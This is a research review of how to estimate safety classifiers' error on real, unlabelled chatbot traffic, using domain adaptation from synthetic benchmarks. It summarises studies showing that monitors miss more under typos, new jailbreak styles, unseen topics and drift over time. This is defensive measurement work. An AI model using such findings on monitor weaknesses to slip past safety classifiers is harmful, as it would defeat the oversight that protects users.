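# Estimating the deployment error of safety classifiers without labelled traffic, using domain adaptation from synthetic to real data

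## What is being estimated, and why are there no labels?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that labels a message safe or unsafe under a written content policy. The message may be a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, whose policy counts the sentence "I will kill you" as violence. A classifier that lets this message through has made an error. The paper adds that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction, so the right label can depend on where the message appears.

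Developers usually measure how often a classifier errs on a benchmark, which is a set of labelled messages. Many of these messages are synthetic, produced by a language model or a template. The classifier then runs on real traffic, which is mostly unlabelled. Unsupervised domain adaptation methods adapt a model from labelled data to unlabelled data of a somewhat different kind. Some of them learn invariant features, meaning an internal representation of messages whose distribution is nearly the same in both datasets. The theory behind these methods bounds the error on the unlabelled data by the error on the labelled data plus a measure of how far the two datasets differ. If such a bound held for a safety classifier and were small enough to be useful, a developer could say how often the classifier errs on real traffic without anyone reading the traffic.

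### The quantities, and a running example

The source domain is the labelled data that developers use to train or test the classifier, here a largely synthetic benchmark. The target domain is the real deployment traffic, which has no labels. Error is the share of all messages in a domain that the classifier gets wrong.

Two kinds of mistake make up the error. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe messages that the classifier flags. The miss rate, m, is the share of unsafe messages that it fails to flag. How much each contributes depends on the prevalence, π, which is the share of messages that are truly unsafe:

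error = π × m + (1 − π) × f

The first term, π × m, is the missed share: the fraction of all messages that are both unsafe and unflagged.

Suppose a classifier has a 5% miss rate and a 2% false-positive rate on a benchmark of 10,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. It misses 250 unsafe prompts and flags 100 safe ones, so its error is 3.5%. Only 1% of the traffic it will face is unsafe. The right-hand column below shows how it would perform on that traffic if both rates stayed the same.

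| | Benchmark | Traffic, if both rates carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Unsafe | 5,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe and missed | 250 | 5 |
| Safe | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Safe but flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Error | 3.5% | 2.03% |
| Missed share | 2.5% | 0.05% |

That column is a hypothesis, and the benchmark does not guarantee that it is right. Suppose the miss rate on real traffic were 50% instead of 5%. The classifier would then miss 50 unsafe messages per 10,000, and its error would be 2.48%, still well below the benchmark figure. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an error of 1%, lower than at either miss rate. Even a correct and tight bound on error could therefore leave a safety team without most of the information it wants, so the miss rate and the missed share need their own names.

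### Why the traffic goes unlabelled

Someone normally has to read a message to label it, and for much commercial traffic nobody at the provider is allowed to. By default, OpenAI logs API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but approved customers can keep their content out of those logs. Under the strictest terms, zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. Some customers could not accept looser terms. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers lack the right to permit human review of their prompts, and adds that abuse detection may be less accurate without it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety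 reports as examples of material that only certain people may see.

During 2026 the providers began to store more data, because some attacks only show up across many requests, but they restricted who could read it. Since June, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero retention, although it has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the retained conversations by default and can get access only through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened in public beta in November, goes further by leaving the data in the customer's own cloud storage and allowing only automated monitoring to access the content from the provider's side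 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives the company the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation.

When reviewers read only flagged messages, they can find false positives but not misses. In the running example, if both rates carry over, the classifier flags 293 of every 10,000 messages, of which 95 are unsafe and 198 are safe. Reviewers who read all 293 would find the 198 false positives but never see the five unsafe messages among the other 9,707. Retention can also depend on flags. For example, Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a policy violation. Under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifier's results, but not the text needed to check them.

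None of this stops a machine from processing the messages, which the classifier must do anyway. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft paper on predicting guardrail mistakes, distinguishes two settings. In a "human eyes-off" setting, people may not inspect the inputs, but models may. In a "machine eyes-off" setting, an evaluating model may not receive the text either, or any numerical representation from which someone could reconstruct it. Domain adaptation belongs to the human eyes-off setting. It needs no labels from the traffic, but the adapted model must train on the traffic, at least as features.

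Even if machines are allowed to read the traffic, that may not be enough to estimate the error. Pogorelec reports that the provider does not use content monitored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train models or classifiers. Taken literally, this rules out fitting a domain-adapted model to the traffic, even one used only to measure error. The customer is in a better position because it holds the data, its staff may read the flagged cases, and in principle they could label a random sample as well.

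Where people may read the traffic, harmful messages are so rare that annotators must label many messages to find a few examples. Markov and colleagues drew random samples from OpenAI's production traffic in 2022 and found that 3.4% of messages had any undesired label. Self-harm made up 0.09%, and hateful content with threats or calls for violence 0.03%. At those rates, an annotator would have to label about 110,000 random messages to collect 100 examples of self-harm, and more than 300,000 to collect 100 of the hateful threats. Using the current model to help choose messages is far more efficient, and about 40% of the messages OpenAI picked that way had an undesired label. But the resulting sample is skewed towards messages the model already scores as suspicious or uncertain, so it is good for training but a poor basis for estimating error unless someone corrects for the selection.

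Each label also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's team wrote detailed instructions, held regular calibration sessions over ambiguous cases, and audited the annotators' work. They also searched their own dataset for likely mistakes, and had a whole batch of suspect labels redone when more than 30% of an audited portion were wrong. The material can also harm the annotators, who spend their days viewing it.

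OpenAI did label about 60,000 production messages for one set of experiments, so the shortage of labels varies by provider. A provider with zero-retention customers has almost none, while a company that is allowed to read its own consumer traffic can label some of it.

### Why benchmarks are often synthetic

Real examples of undesired content are scarce, which makes traffic hard to label and benchmarks hard to fill. When OpenAI started building its classifier, it could find few public datasets for self-harm or extremely graphic violence. It faced a cold-start problem because it needed examples to train a model and a model to search its traffic efficiently for more examples. Markov and colleagues therefore generated synthetic examples by prompting GPT-3, an early large language model, with templates. One template was for an online forum post in which a friend describes a teenager's self-harm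 the previous week. The post had to contain some writing errors, include the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The team varied these details at random to make the dataset diverse. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of searching, they gave the language model real undesired examples to imitate and sent the output to annotators.

Legal and ethical limits also restrict the use and sharing of real data. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, lists cases in which researchers generated abusive text because they could not use or reveal the real data. For the most sensitive material, synthetic substitutes can allow only trained law-enforcement specialists to handle the originals. Privacy and legal constraints kept OpenAI from sharing the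 test set that contained its production traffic. The company instead released a substitute drawn from public web pages and model-generated text, so an outside developer who uses it is testing on partly synthetic data.

Johansson and colleagues describe two limits of synthetic data. Generating more of it does not capture changes in the real population after the original data was collected, and a generator may leave out low-probability events. The second limit is serious for a safety benchmark, because the unsafe messages a classifier misses are often the unusual ones.

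### Improving a classifier and estimating its error

Unsupervised domain adaptation usually serves to build a better classifier for the target domain. In deployment monitoring, it can instead be used to estimate an existing classifier's error on that domain, without changing the classifier. Evidence that it works for one purpose is easily mistaken for evidence that it works for the other.

OpenAI's moderation work used domain adaptation to improve a classifier. Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabelled production messages to the training run and pushed the model towards features that looked alike in public and production data. They measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks unsafe messages above safe ones. When only public data was labelled, adaptation raised the self-harm score on production traffic from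 0.063 to 0.281. It lowered the score for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.476 after synthetic examples were added to the training set.

The team knew about the gain and the loss because it had a validation set of labelled production messages, about 5,500 in the paper's related experiments. Adaptation produced a different model, in one case a much better one, but no estimate of how often that model or the original erred on traffic. Estimating a classifier's error requires a further argument, either a theorem that relates error on the target data to measurable quantities or a track record of predictions checked against real labels.

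Faulkner and colleagues work on the estimation problem directly, but without domain adaptation. They treat the guardrail as a fixed black box and train a second model to predict the probability that the guardrail's decision on each message is correct. They caution against interpreting those probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

### Three ways in which traffic can differ

Inferring a classifier's error on traffic from its error on a benchmark requires an assumption about how the traffic differs from the benchmark. Here x denotes a message and y its true label.

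- **Covariate shift**: the mix of messages, p(x), changes, but the probability p(y | x) that a given message is unsafe does not. OpenAI's production prompts were usually much longer than the tweets and encyclopedia text in public datasets, and that would be pure covariate shift if annotators would label any given text the same way in both places.
- **Label shift**: the prevalence, p(y), changes, but unsafe messages look the same in both domains, and so do safe ones. The running example is a case of it if the 1% of unsafe traffic resembles the unsafe half of the benchmark and the safe traffic resembles the safe half.
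- **Conditional shift**: the relation between messages and labels itself changes, so that the same text deserves a different label. "I will kill you" is violent content on the benchmark and an acceptable line of dialogue in an application for novelists whose policy permits it.

Covariate shift and label shift generally cannot both hold. For example, an ambiguous prompt may be equally common among unsafe and safe messages. On a benchmark where half the messages are unsafe, that prompt is unsafe half the time. In traffic where only 1% of messages are unsafe but the mix of messages within each class is the same, Bayes' rule makes it unsafe 1% of the time. This violates covariate shift, which assumes that the probability of harm given the text stays the same. Both can hold only in special cases, such as when the text fully determines the label.

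What a developer can estimate without labels depends on the kind of shift they assume, and they cannot tell which assumption is right from the traffic alone. Unlabelled messages provide information about p(x) in the target domain but no direct information about y. For example, dialogue from the novelists' application would look the same whether its policy allowed or banned threats.

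## How much does performance change between benchmarks and real traffic?

The most direct test would compare a classifier's error on a benchmark with its error on a random, labelled sample of the traffic it screens. Most published studies have to use a substitute for one of these, such as another public dataset in place of the traffic sample.

OpenAI's moderation work came fairly close to this comparison, though its data dates from 2022. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's production traffic, and they attributed this to two differences. First, production messages were longer and contained few-shot prompts, in which the user shows a language model several worked examples before the real request. Second, annotators had labelled the public datasets using different categories and rules.

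The table shows how common each category was in randomly sampled production messages. It also gives the area under the precision-recall curve on a production validation set for two models. One was trained on about 90,000 public examples, and the other was trained on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production messages.

| Category | Share of production messages | Score, public data only | Score, with synthetic and production data |
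|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.698 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.592 | 0.911 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.258 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.490 | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.443 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 0.417 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.393 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.621 |
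| Any undesired label | 3.4% | | |

For self-harm, the synthetic examples alone raised the score only from 0.063 to 0.086, so nearly all the gain came with the production data. The experiment cannot separate the effect of longer text from that of different labelling rules, because the production messages had both the right style and the right labels.

The smallest prevalence figures are uncertain. The experiment drew about 2,000 random messages in each of three rounds, so if the percentages come from those rounds, 0.03% is about two messages and 0.09% is about five. Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for sampled user prompts, 0.04% for self-harm and 0.017% for hateful threats. These figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates for one company's users in 2022.

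### How large the drops are

A public dataset that was not used to train the classifier can substitute for real traffic. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included harmless requests, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent processes). The classifiers were activation probes, which are small models that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a message.

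Fomin first tested the probes in the usual way, on prompts from the same datasets as the training data, and then on datasets held out of training entirely. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC (the probability that a random unsafe message scores higher than a random safe one) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales may not match.

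The results for single datasets avoid that problem, but they vary widely. On a set of harmless business emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the probe's training data excluded that source. On a set containing only attacks, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On a third dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Each pair of figures comes from two different samples, so the sizes of these changes are approximate. Still, if the running example's traffic resembled the emails, false positives alone would raise the error from 2% to about 17%.

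One likely reason for the gap is that a probe can score well on the usual test by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so the source was often enough to predict the label, and a separate model could identify the source from the activations 89% of the time. But when Fomin took a related classifier and removed 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

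*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on 29 datasets. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. Both papers come from the security company Zenity and share an author, so this is not an independent replication. Fomin also warns that a held-out public dataset can be harder or easier than production traffic.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic data written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural text. The probes are meant to detect conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, which is not quite the same as detecting unsafe content. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best probe missed 57% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor missed 45%.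 Real traffic could well be harder, since the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. Adding 32 labelled examples from the test domain to the training data improved the probes significantly.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how much worse a probe performs when trained on synthetic text. A probe trained on the test distribution reached an AUROC of about 0.98. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations, written by a generator given only the definition of the concept, scored 0.84 to 0.90 for high-stakes situations and 0.87 to 0.89 for harmful replies. Describing the test conversations to the generator raised the high-stakes scores to between 0.93 and 0.95, but it helped little with harmful replies and made one generator's data worse. The test sets came from public dialogues, red-team transcripts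 and written dilemmas, so they are only stand-ins for real traffic.

### Style, length and language

Typing errors give the cleanest evidence on the effect of style, because adding them changes neither the topic nor the correct label. David and colleagues tested a probe that missed 2.6% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding about three ordinary slips to each message, such as a neighbouring-key typo or a misplaced capital, raised the miss rate to 14.6%. Moving the decision threshold could not fully restore performance. A developer who tracked only AUROC would hardly have noticed the decline, because it fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925.

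The paper cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical noise, but David and colleagues do not claim that their mix of errors matches what users type. The effect also depended heavily on the probe's design. This probe read the activations at a single position at the end of the message, while a probe that averaged the activations over the last 16 positions lost less than one percentage point.

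Performance can also drop when inputs get longer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they report that existing probes generalised poorly from short to long inputs. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed diverse training data to generalise broadly.

When Checkervarty trained probes on real examples of the same kind of conversation as the test, AUROC reached 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of that kind, AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more examples did not close the gap. Since the kind of conversation was the same, the difference probably comes from the generator's writing style.

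There is less evidence on how language affects performance. McKenzie and colleagues generated synthetic data in English, French, German and Hindi, and found no significant effect on accuracy when they trained a probe on some of these languages and tested it on others. However, all four languages are widely spoken, and the same model wrote all the text. The training set for OpenAI's 2022 classifier was only about 5% non-English, and the company had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

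Changes in style, length and language are covariate shift as long as the same message would still get the same label. Error can still change a great deal, because real traffic contains more of the messages that the classifier often misclassifies.

### Topics that the benchmark leaves out

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, on public benchmarks and on messages from the guardrail's own traffic. The paper reports F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe messages that are flagged). The version deployed in March, before the company began updating the guardrail from production failures in April 2026, scored between 77.0 and 93.7 on six public benchmarks. On six test sets drawn mainly from production, it scored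 between 21.6 and 84.1.

Sangfor built the six sets around threats that it already knew the guardrail was missing: three new kinds of jailbreak and three harmful topics that the guardrail had not been trained on. The results show how badly the guardrail performed on those threats, but not how much of the traffic contained them, so they don't establish how it performed on traffic as a whole.

The guardrail's main type of error varied with the type of message. On requests for help with gambling, it missed 57% of the harmful messages and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. On messages framed as role-play, it missed under 3% of the harmful messages but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After six updates, it scored at least 96 on all six production sets. None of the public benchmark scores had changed by more than about three points, so they reflected almost nothing of either the failures or the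 repairs.

A synthetic benchmark can also overstate how well a classifier copes with a change of topic. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. For harmful replies, the median AUROC was 0.86 when all the conversations were synthetic and 0.75 when they were all real. For high-stakes situations, the corresponding medians were 0.98 and 0.87.

Covariate shift occurs when traffic includes a topic that the policy already covers but the benchmark lacks. If the company bans something it used to allow, the same text gets a new label, which is conditional shift. Ming and colleagues mention newly regulated content as one source of gaps, so their harmful categories may include both kinds of shift.

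### Users who adapt

Jailbreaks change as model developers block old ones and users share new ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Many of the jailbreaks come from a website where users voted for prompts that worked, and the researchers used the votes to simulate how often each would appear on a given day. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the rise reflects users adapting to chatbots in general. The detector's performance might have declined faster if attackers had been trying to evade it.

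The change was gradual enough for the detector to adapt by training on its own predictions. With weekly retraining and no new human labels, the miss rate was 0.3% instead of 4%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But Piet and colleagues warn that this method fails when an attack is completely new.

They treat the change as covariate shift, meaning that the mix of prompts and the prevalence may vary, but any given prompt keeps its label. The change cannot be pure label shift, because the unsafe messages look different from month to month.

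### Prevalence

A change in prevalence alone, called label shift, does not affect the miss rate or false-positive rate, but it does affect other common measures, such as precision and F1. In the running example, 97.9% of the prompts flagged on the half-unsafe benchmark are truly unsafe. In traffic that is 1% unsafe, 32% of flagged prompts are truly unsafe, and F1 falls from 96 to 48.

Most test sets contain far more unsafe material than the 3.4% OpenAI found. Fomin's prompts were 47% malicious, McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets exactly, and 17% of the prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* are jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues' error rates for gambling imply that nearly half of that test set was harmful. With the same error rates in ordinary traffic, the guardrail's F1 would have been much lower than the 52 it scored on that set.

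Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares flag rates for classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One system, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, flagged 0.038% of production traffic. A later system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a December 2025 trial, compared with 0.38% reported earlier for the previous generation.

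These figures are the share of traffic flagged, not the error rate or the share of traffic that is harmful. They do limit false positives, since a system that flags 0.05% of traffic can't wrongly flag more than that, but they don't limit how many harmful requests it misses. The fall from 0.1% to 0.038% could mean that production traffic has fewer harmful requests than WildChat, fewer harmless requests that look suspicious, or more harmful requests that the classifier fails to recognise.

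### Contaminated benchmarks and mismatched labels

Performance can also drop from benchmark to traffic because the benchmark score was inflated. If a guardrail's developers trained it on the benchmark's own prompts, its score partly reflects memorization, and it will do worse on any fresh test, even one that is no harder. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that one guardrail's accuracy fell by 57 points, from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, while the most stable of the ten guardrails tested fell by 6.5 points. Training on the public prompts is a suspected cause, but the study did not establish it, and the newly written set had only 145 prompts. The typing-error result does not have this problem, because David and colleagues compared clean and altered versions of the same held-out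 messages.

Differences in labelling policy are a form of conditional shift, and they can make a classifier look worse than it is. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, an existing service for scoring toxic comments. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on hateful content in a test set labelled under its own taxonomy (0.797 against 0.691). Perspective scored higher on "toxic" comments in a public dataset from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer (0.977 against 0.930). OpenAI's taxonomy has no "toxic" category, so the team had to use an approximate match. Some of Perspective's lead on the Jigsaw dataset may therefore come from that mismatch rather than from errors in how OpenAI's classifier applies its own policy.

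The Sangfor tests include a more extreme case, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, on which Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.9 and Google's ShieldGemma-9B had 0.1. Ming and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall across their tests to language, since both guardrails are built around English and the traffic mixes Chinese and English. Policy probably explains a large part too. A guardrail with no rule against such claims will let them through however well it processes Chinese, which is correct under its own policy.

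## How are invariant features learned from unlabelled traffic?

Every message can be labelled by whether it came from the benchmark or the traffic, without manual annotation. Methods for learning invariant features train on these labels. They adjust the features until a message's origin is hard to predict from them, while keeping them good enough to separate safe from unsafe messages on the benchmark. The error bound that motivates this approach also contains a remaining term that cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

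*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) describes learning invariant features as one of several approaches to domain adaptation. Others translate examples from one domain into the style of the other, or keep separate normalisation statistics for each. Much of the appeal is avoiding the work of labelling real data. In one dataset of street scenes, annotating a single real image took about an hour and a half, whereas synthetic scenes take little work to generate.

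### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a network with three parts. An encoder turns each input into a vector of features. A label head predicts the label from those features, and a domain discriminator predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. For a safety classifier, one training step would go like this:

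1. The encoder computes features for a batch of messages, half of them from the labelled benchmark and half from the unlabelled traffic.
2. The label head predicts safe or unsafe for the benchmark messages. Comparing its predictions with the known labels gives the label loss.
3. The discriminator gives every message in the batch a probability of coming from the benchmark. Comparing these with the true origins gives the domain loss.
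4. The label head's parameters move so as to reduce the label loss, and the discriminator's parameters move so as to reduce the domain loss.
5. The encoder's parameters move so as to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

The last step makes the method adversarial. Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. It passes features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. With θ for the encoder's parameters, μ for the step size and w for the weight on alignment, the encoder's update is:

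θ ← θ − μ × (gradient of label loss − w × gradient of domain loss)

With a plus sign before w, the same update would make the two domains easier to tell apart. Over the whole of training, the encoder and label head minimise

source loss + w × D(source features, target features)

where D is a measure of how far apart the two distributions of features are. In the adversarial version, D is high when the best available discriminator has a low loss. If the features are indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than answer 50% every time, at a cost of log 2, or about 0.69 per message. If the features separate perfectly, its loss can approach zero.

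The labels of the traffic appear nowhere in this objective. It can therefore fall steadily while the label head gets worse on traffic.

The discriminator's signal is mostly noise at first, so in their image experiments Ganin and colleagues raised the weight w gradually from 0 to 1, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by halfway. For smaller experiments they chose w by "reverse validation". They trained an adapted model and used its predictions to label the target data. They then trained a second model on those labels, adapting it back to the source, and tested it on source examples with known labels. Reverse validation helps choose between settings without target labels, but it doesn't estimate the error on the target.

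Several of their tests adapted networks from synthetic to real images. A network trained on about 500,000 digits drawn from computer fonts read photographed house numbers with 86.7% accuracy. Adaptation raised this to 91.1%, close to the 92.2% of a network trained on labelled photographs. On road signs, adaptation raised accuracy from 79.0% to 88.7%, but a network trained on labelled real signs reached 99.8%, so the adapted network made more than fifty times as many errors. Adaptation from handwritten digits to house numbers did not improve on the original accuracy of about 25%. The researchers could distinguish these three outcomes because they had labels for the target images.

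### Wasserstein distance and mean discrepancy

When the two sets of features lie far apart, a discriminator can separate them almost perfectly, so the gradient that reaches the encoder is close to zero and the features barely move. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by using the Wasserstein distance as D. This is the smallest average distance that the source features would have to travel to match the distribution of the target features. If each message had a single feature, equal to 0 for all benchmark messages and 30 for all traffic messages, the distance would be 30. It would fall to 3 if the traffic moved to 3. A discriminator could be perfect in both cases, so its loss would show no progress.

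A second network, the Wasserstein critic, estimates this distance by giving each feature vector a score. Its training widens the gap between the average scores of the two domains:

D = largest value of (mean score on source − mean score on target)

The Wasserstein critic's score must not change faster than the features do, a condition called 1-Lipschitz. Otherwise the critic could make the distance ten times larger by multiplying all its scores by ten. One way to enforce the condition is to clip the critic's weights to a small range after each update. Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty when the slope of the score differs from 1, because clipping can waste the critic's capacity and make gradients vanish or explode. They also update the critic several times for each encoder update, so that the encoder is trained on a reasonable estimate of the distance.

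Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does without a second network. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, use this form:

MMD² = ‖mean of φ(source features) − mean of φ(target features)‖²

Here φ maps the features into a much larger space, so that matching the averages there matches more than the averages of the original features. Computing φ itself is unnecessary, because the formula equals the average similarity between pairs of source messages, plus the average similarity between pairs of target messages, minus twice the average similarity between source and target messages. Tran and colleagues measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

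Any distance a developer picks compares all the benchmark messages with all the traffic, without separating safe from unsafe. This can do harm when the share of unsafe messages differs between the two.

### OpenAI's moderation experiment

Markov and colleagues tested alignment on a real moderation classifier. They used the Wasserstein version with clipped weights and set w to 0.01. In their experience, this version trained more stably than the original discriminator and gave better results on production traffic.

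The team compared three labelled training sets: the 90,000 public examples alone, those plus the 69,000 synthetic examples, and all of these plus the 60,000 labelled production messages. On each set they trained one model without adaptation and one with it, which also used the 100,000 unlabelled production messages. They trained each model three times and averaged its scores on a validation set of labelled production messages.

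The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the flagging threshold is lowered. If a test set contains two unsafe messages and the model ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, and the area is roughly their average, 0.75. A random ranking scores about the category's prevalence, so a low score for a very rare category can still be far above chance.

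| Category | Public | Public, adapted | With synthetic | With synthetic, adapted | With production labels | With production labels, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
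| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Hateful threats or calls for violence | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |

With only public labels, adaptation raised scores in all eight categories, by 0.147 on average. When the training set included synthetic examples, the average gain was 0.075, all from self-harm and extremely graphic violence. Scores in the other six categories fell slightly on average, mostly because the score for hateful content fell. With labelled production data, the average gain was only 0.015, and scores fell in three categories.

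Adding production labels usually improved scores far more than domain adaptation did. For self-harm, a model trained on public and synthetic data scored 0.296 with adaptation and 0.621 with production labels instead. The exception was extremely graphic violence, where the adapted model without production labels scored higher (0.507) than the unadapted model with them (0.443).

The scores for the rarest categories may be noisy. A random validation set of about 5,500 messages, the size used in the paper's related experiment, would contain about five self-harm messages and two hateful threats. Unless Markov and colleagues included extra examples of these categories, a few messages could have changed these scores a lot.

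Adaptation improved the ranking in most categories, but identifying those categories required labelled production messages, because training lowers the Wasserstein distance whether the ranking of hateful content gets better or worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that where adaptation made the ranking worse, the model had found no representation that suited both the public and production data.

AUPRC also does not measure error, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If adaptation halved every score, AUPRC would not change, but a classifier that flags messages scoring above 0.5 would flag nothing and miss every unsafe message. The team did not report a test of whether alignment can estimate error, which would have required them to fix a threshold, predict the production error from the source error and the distance, and compare the prediction with the labels.

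### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use adversarial alignment, but recent papers often treat it as a baseline for a newer method to beat. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) describes it with the same reversed gradient and rising weight that Ganin and colleagues used. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) says it is widely used in hate speech detection, where a discriminator helps remove platform-specific features.

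Tran and colleagues tested alignment on modern text representations. They froze several language models, trained a small adapter on each with labelled product and restaurant reviews, and used unlabelled text from two other domains for alignment. On movie reviews, which resemble the training data, adversarial alignment, MMD or both together changed macro F1 (F1 averaged over the positive and negative classes) by between −2.0 and +0.3 points. On financial news, which differs much more from the training data, using both kinds of alignment raised the macro F1 of a small general-purpose model from 30.9 to 63.7, but adversarial alignment alone lowered that of FinBERT, a model already trained on financial text, from 90.2 to 79.6.

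The financial test set had only 93 sentences, and most results come from a single run, so the exact effect sizes mean little. Training order also seems to have mattered a lot. The largest model averaged about 43 when the researchers adapted it directly to financial news, but scored 94 when they adapted it to movie reviews first. Still, as in OpenAI's result, alignment helped most where the model had learned least about the target. Many current safety classifiers start from large language models trained on much ordinary user text, so alignment may help them less.

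*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) compared methods on transfer to tweets. Domain-adversarial training did slightly worse than all the alternatives in the paper's summary, leaving a performance gap of 0.264 between the training domains and the tweets, compared with 0.238 to 0.248 for the others.

In the study closest to safety classification, Fomin found that adversarial training did not close the performance gap between familiar and unseen datasets for probes that detect malicious prompts. This was a harder problem than adapting to traffic, because Fomin withheld the test dataset completely, including its unlabelled prompts. A classifier using sparse features, an interpretable decomposition of the model's activations, identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Even with unlabelled traffic, an encoder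 that removes information about the dataset may also remove some of the information needed to detect attacks, because the directions that identify the dataset partly overlap with those that identify attacks.

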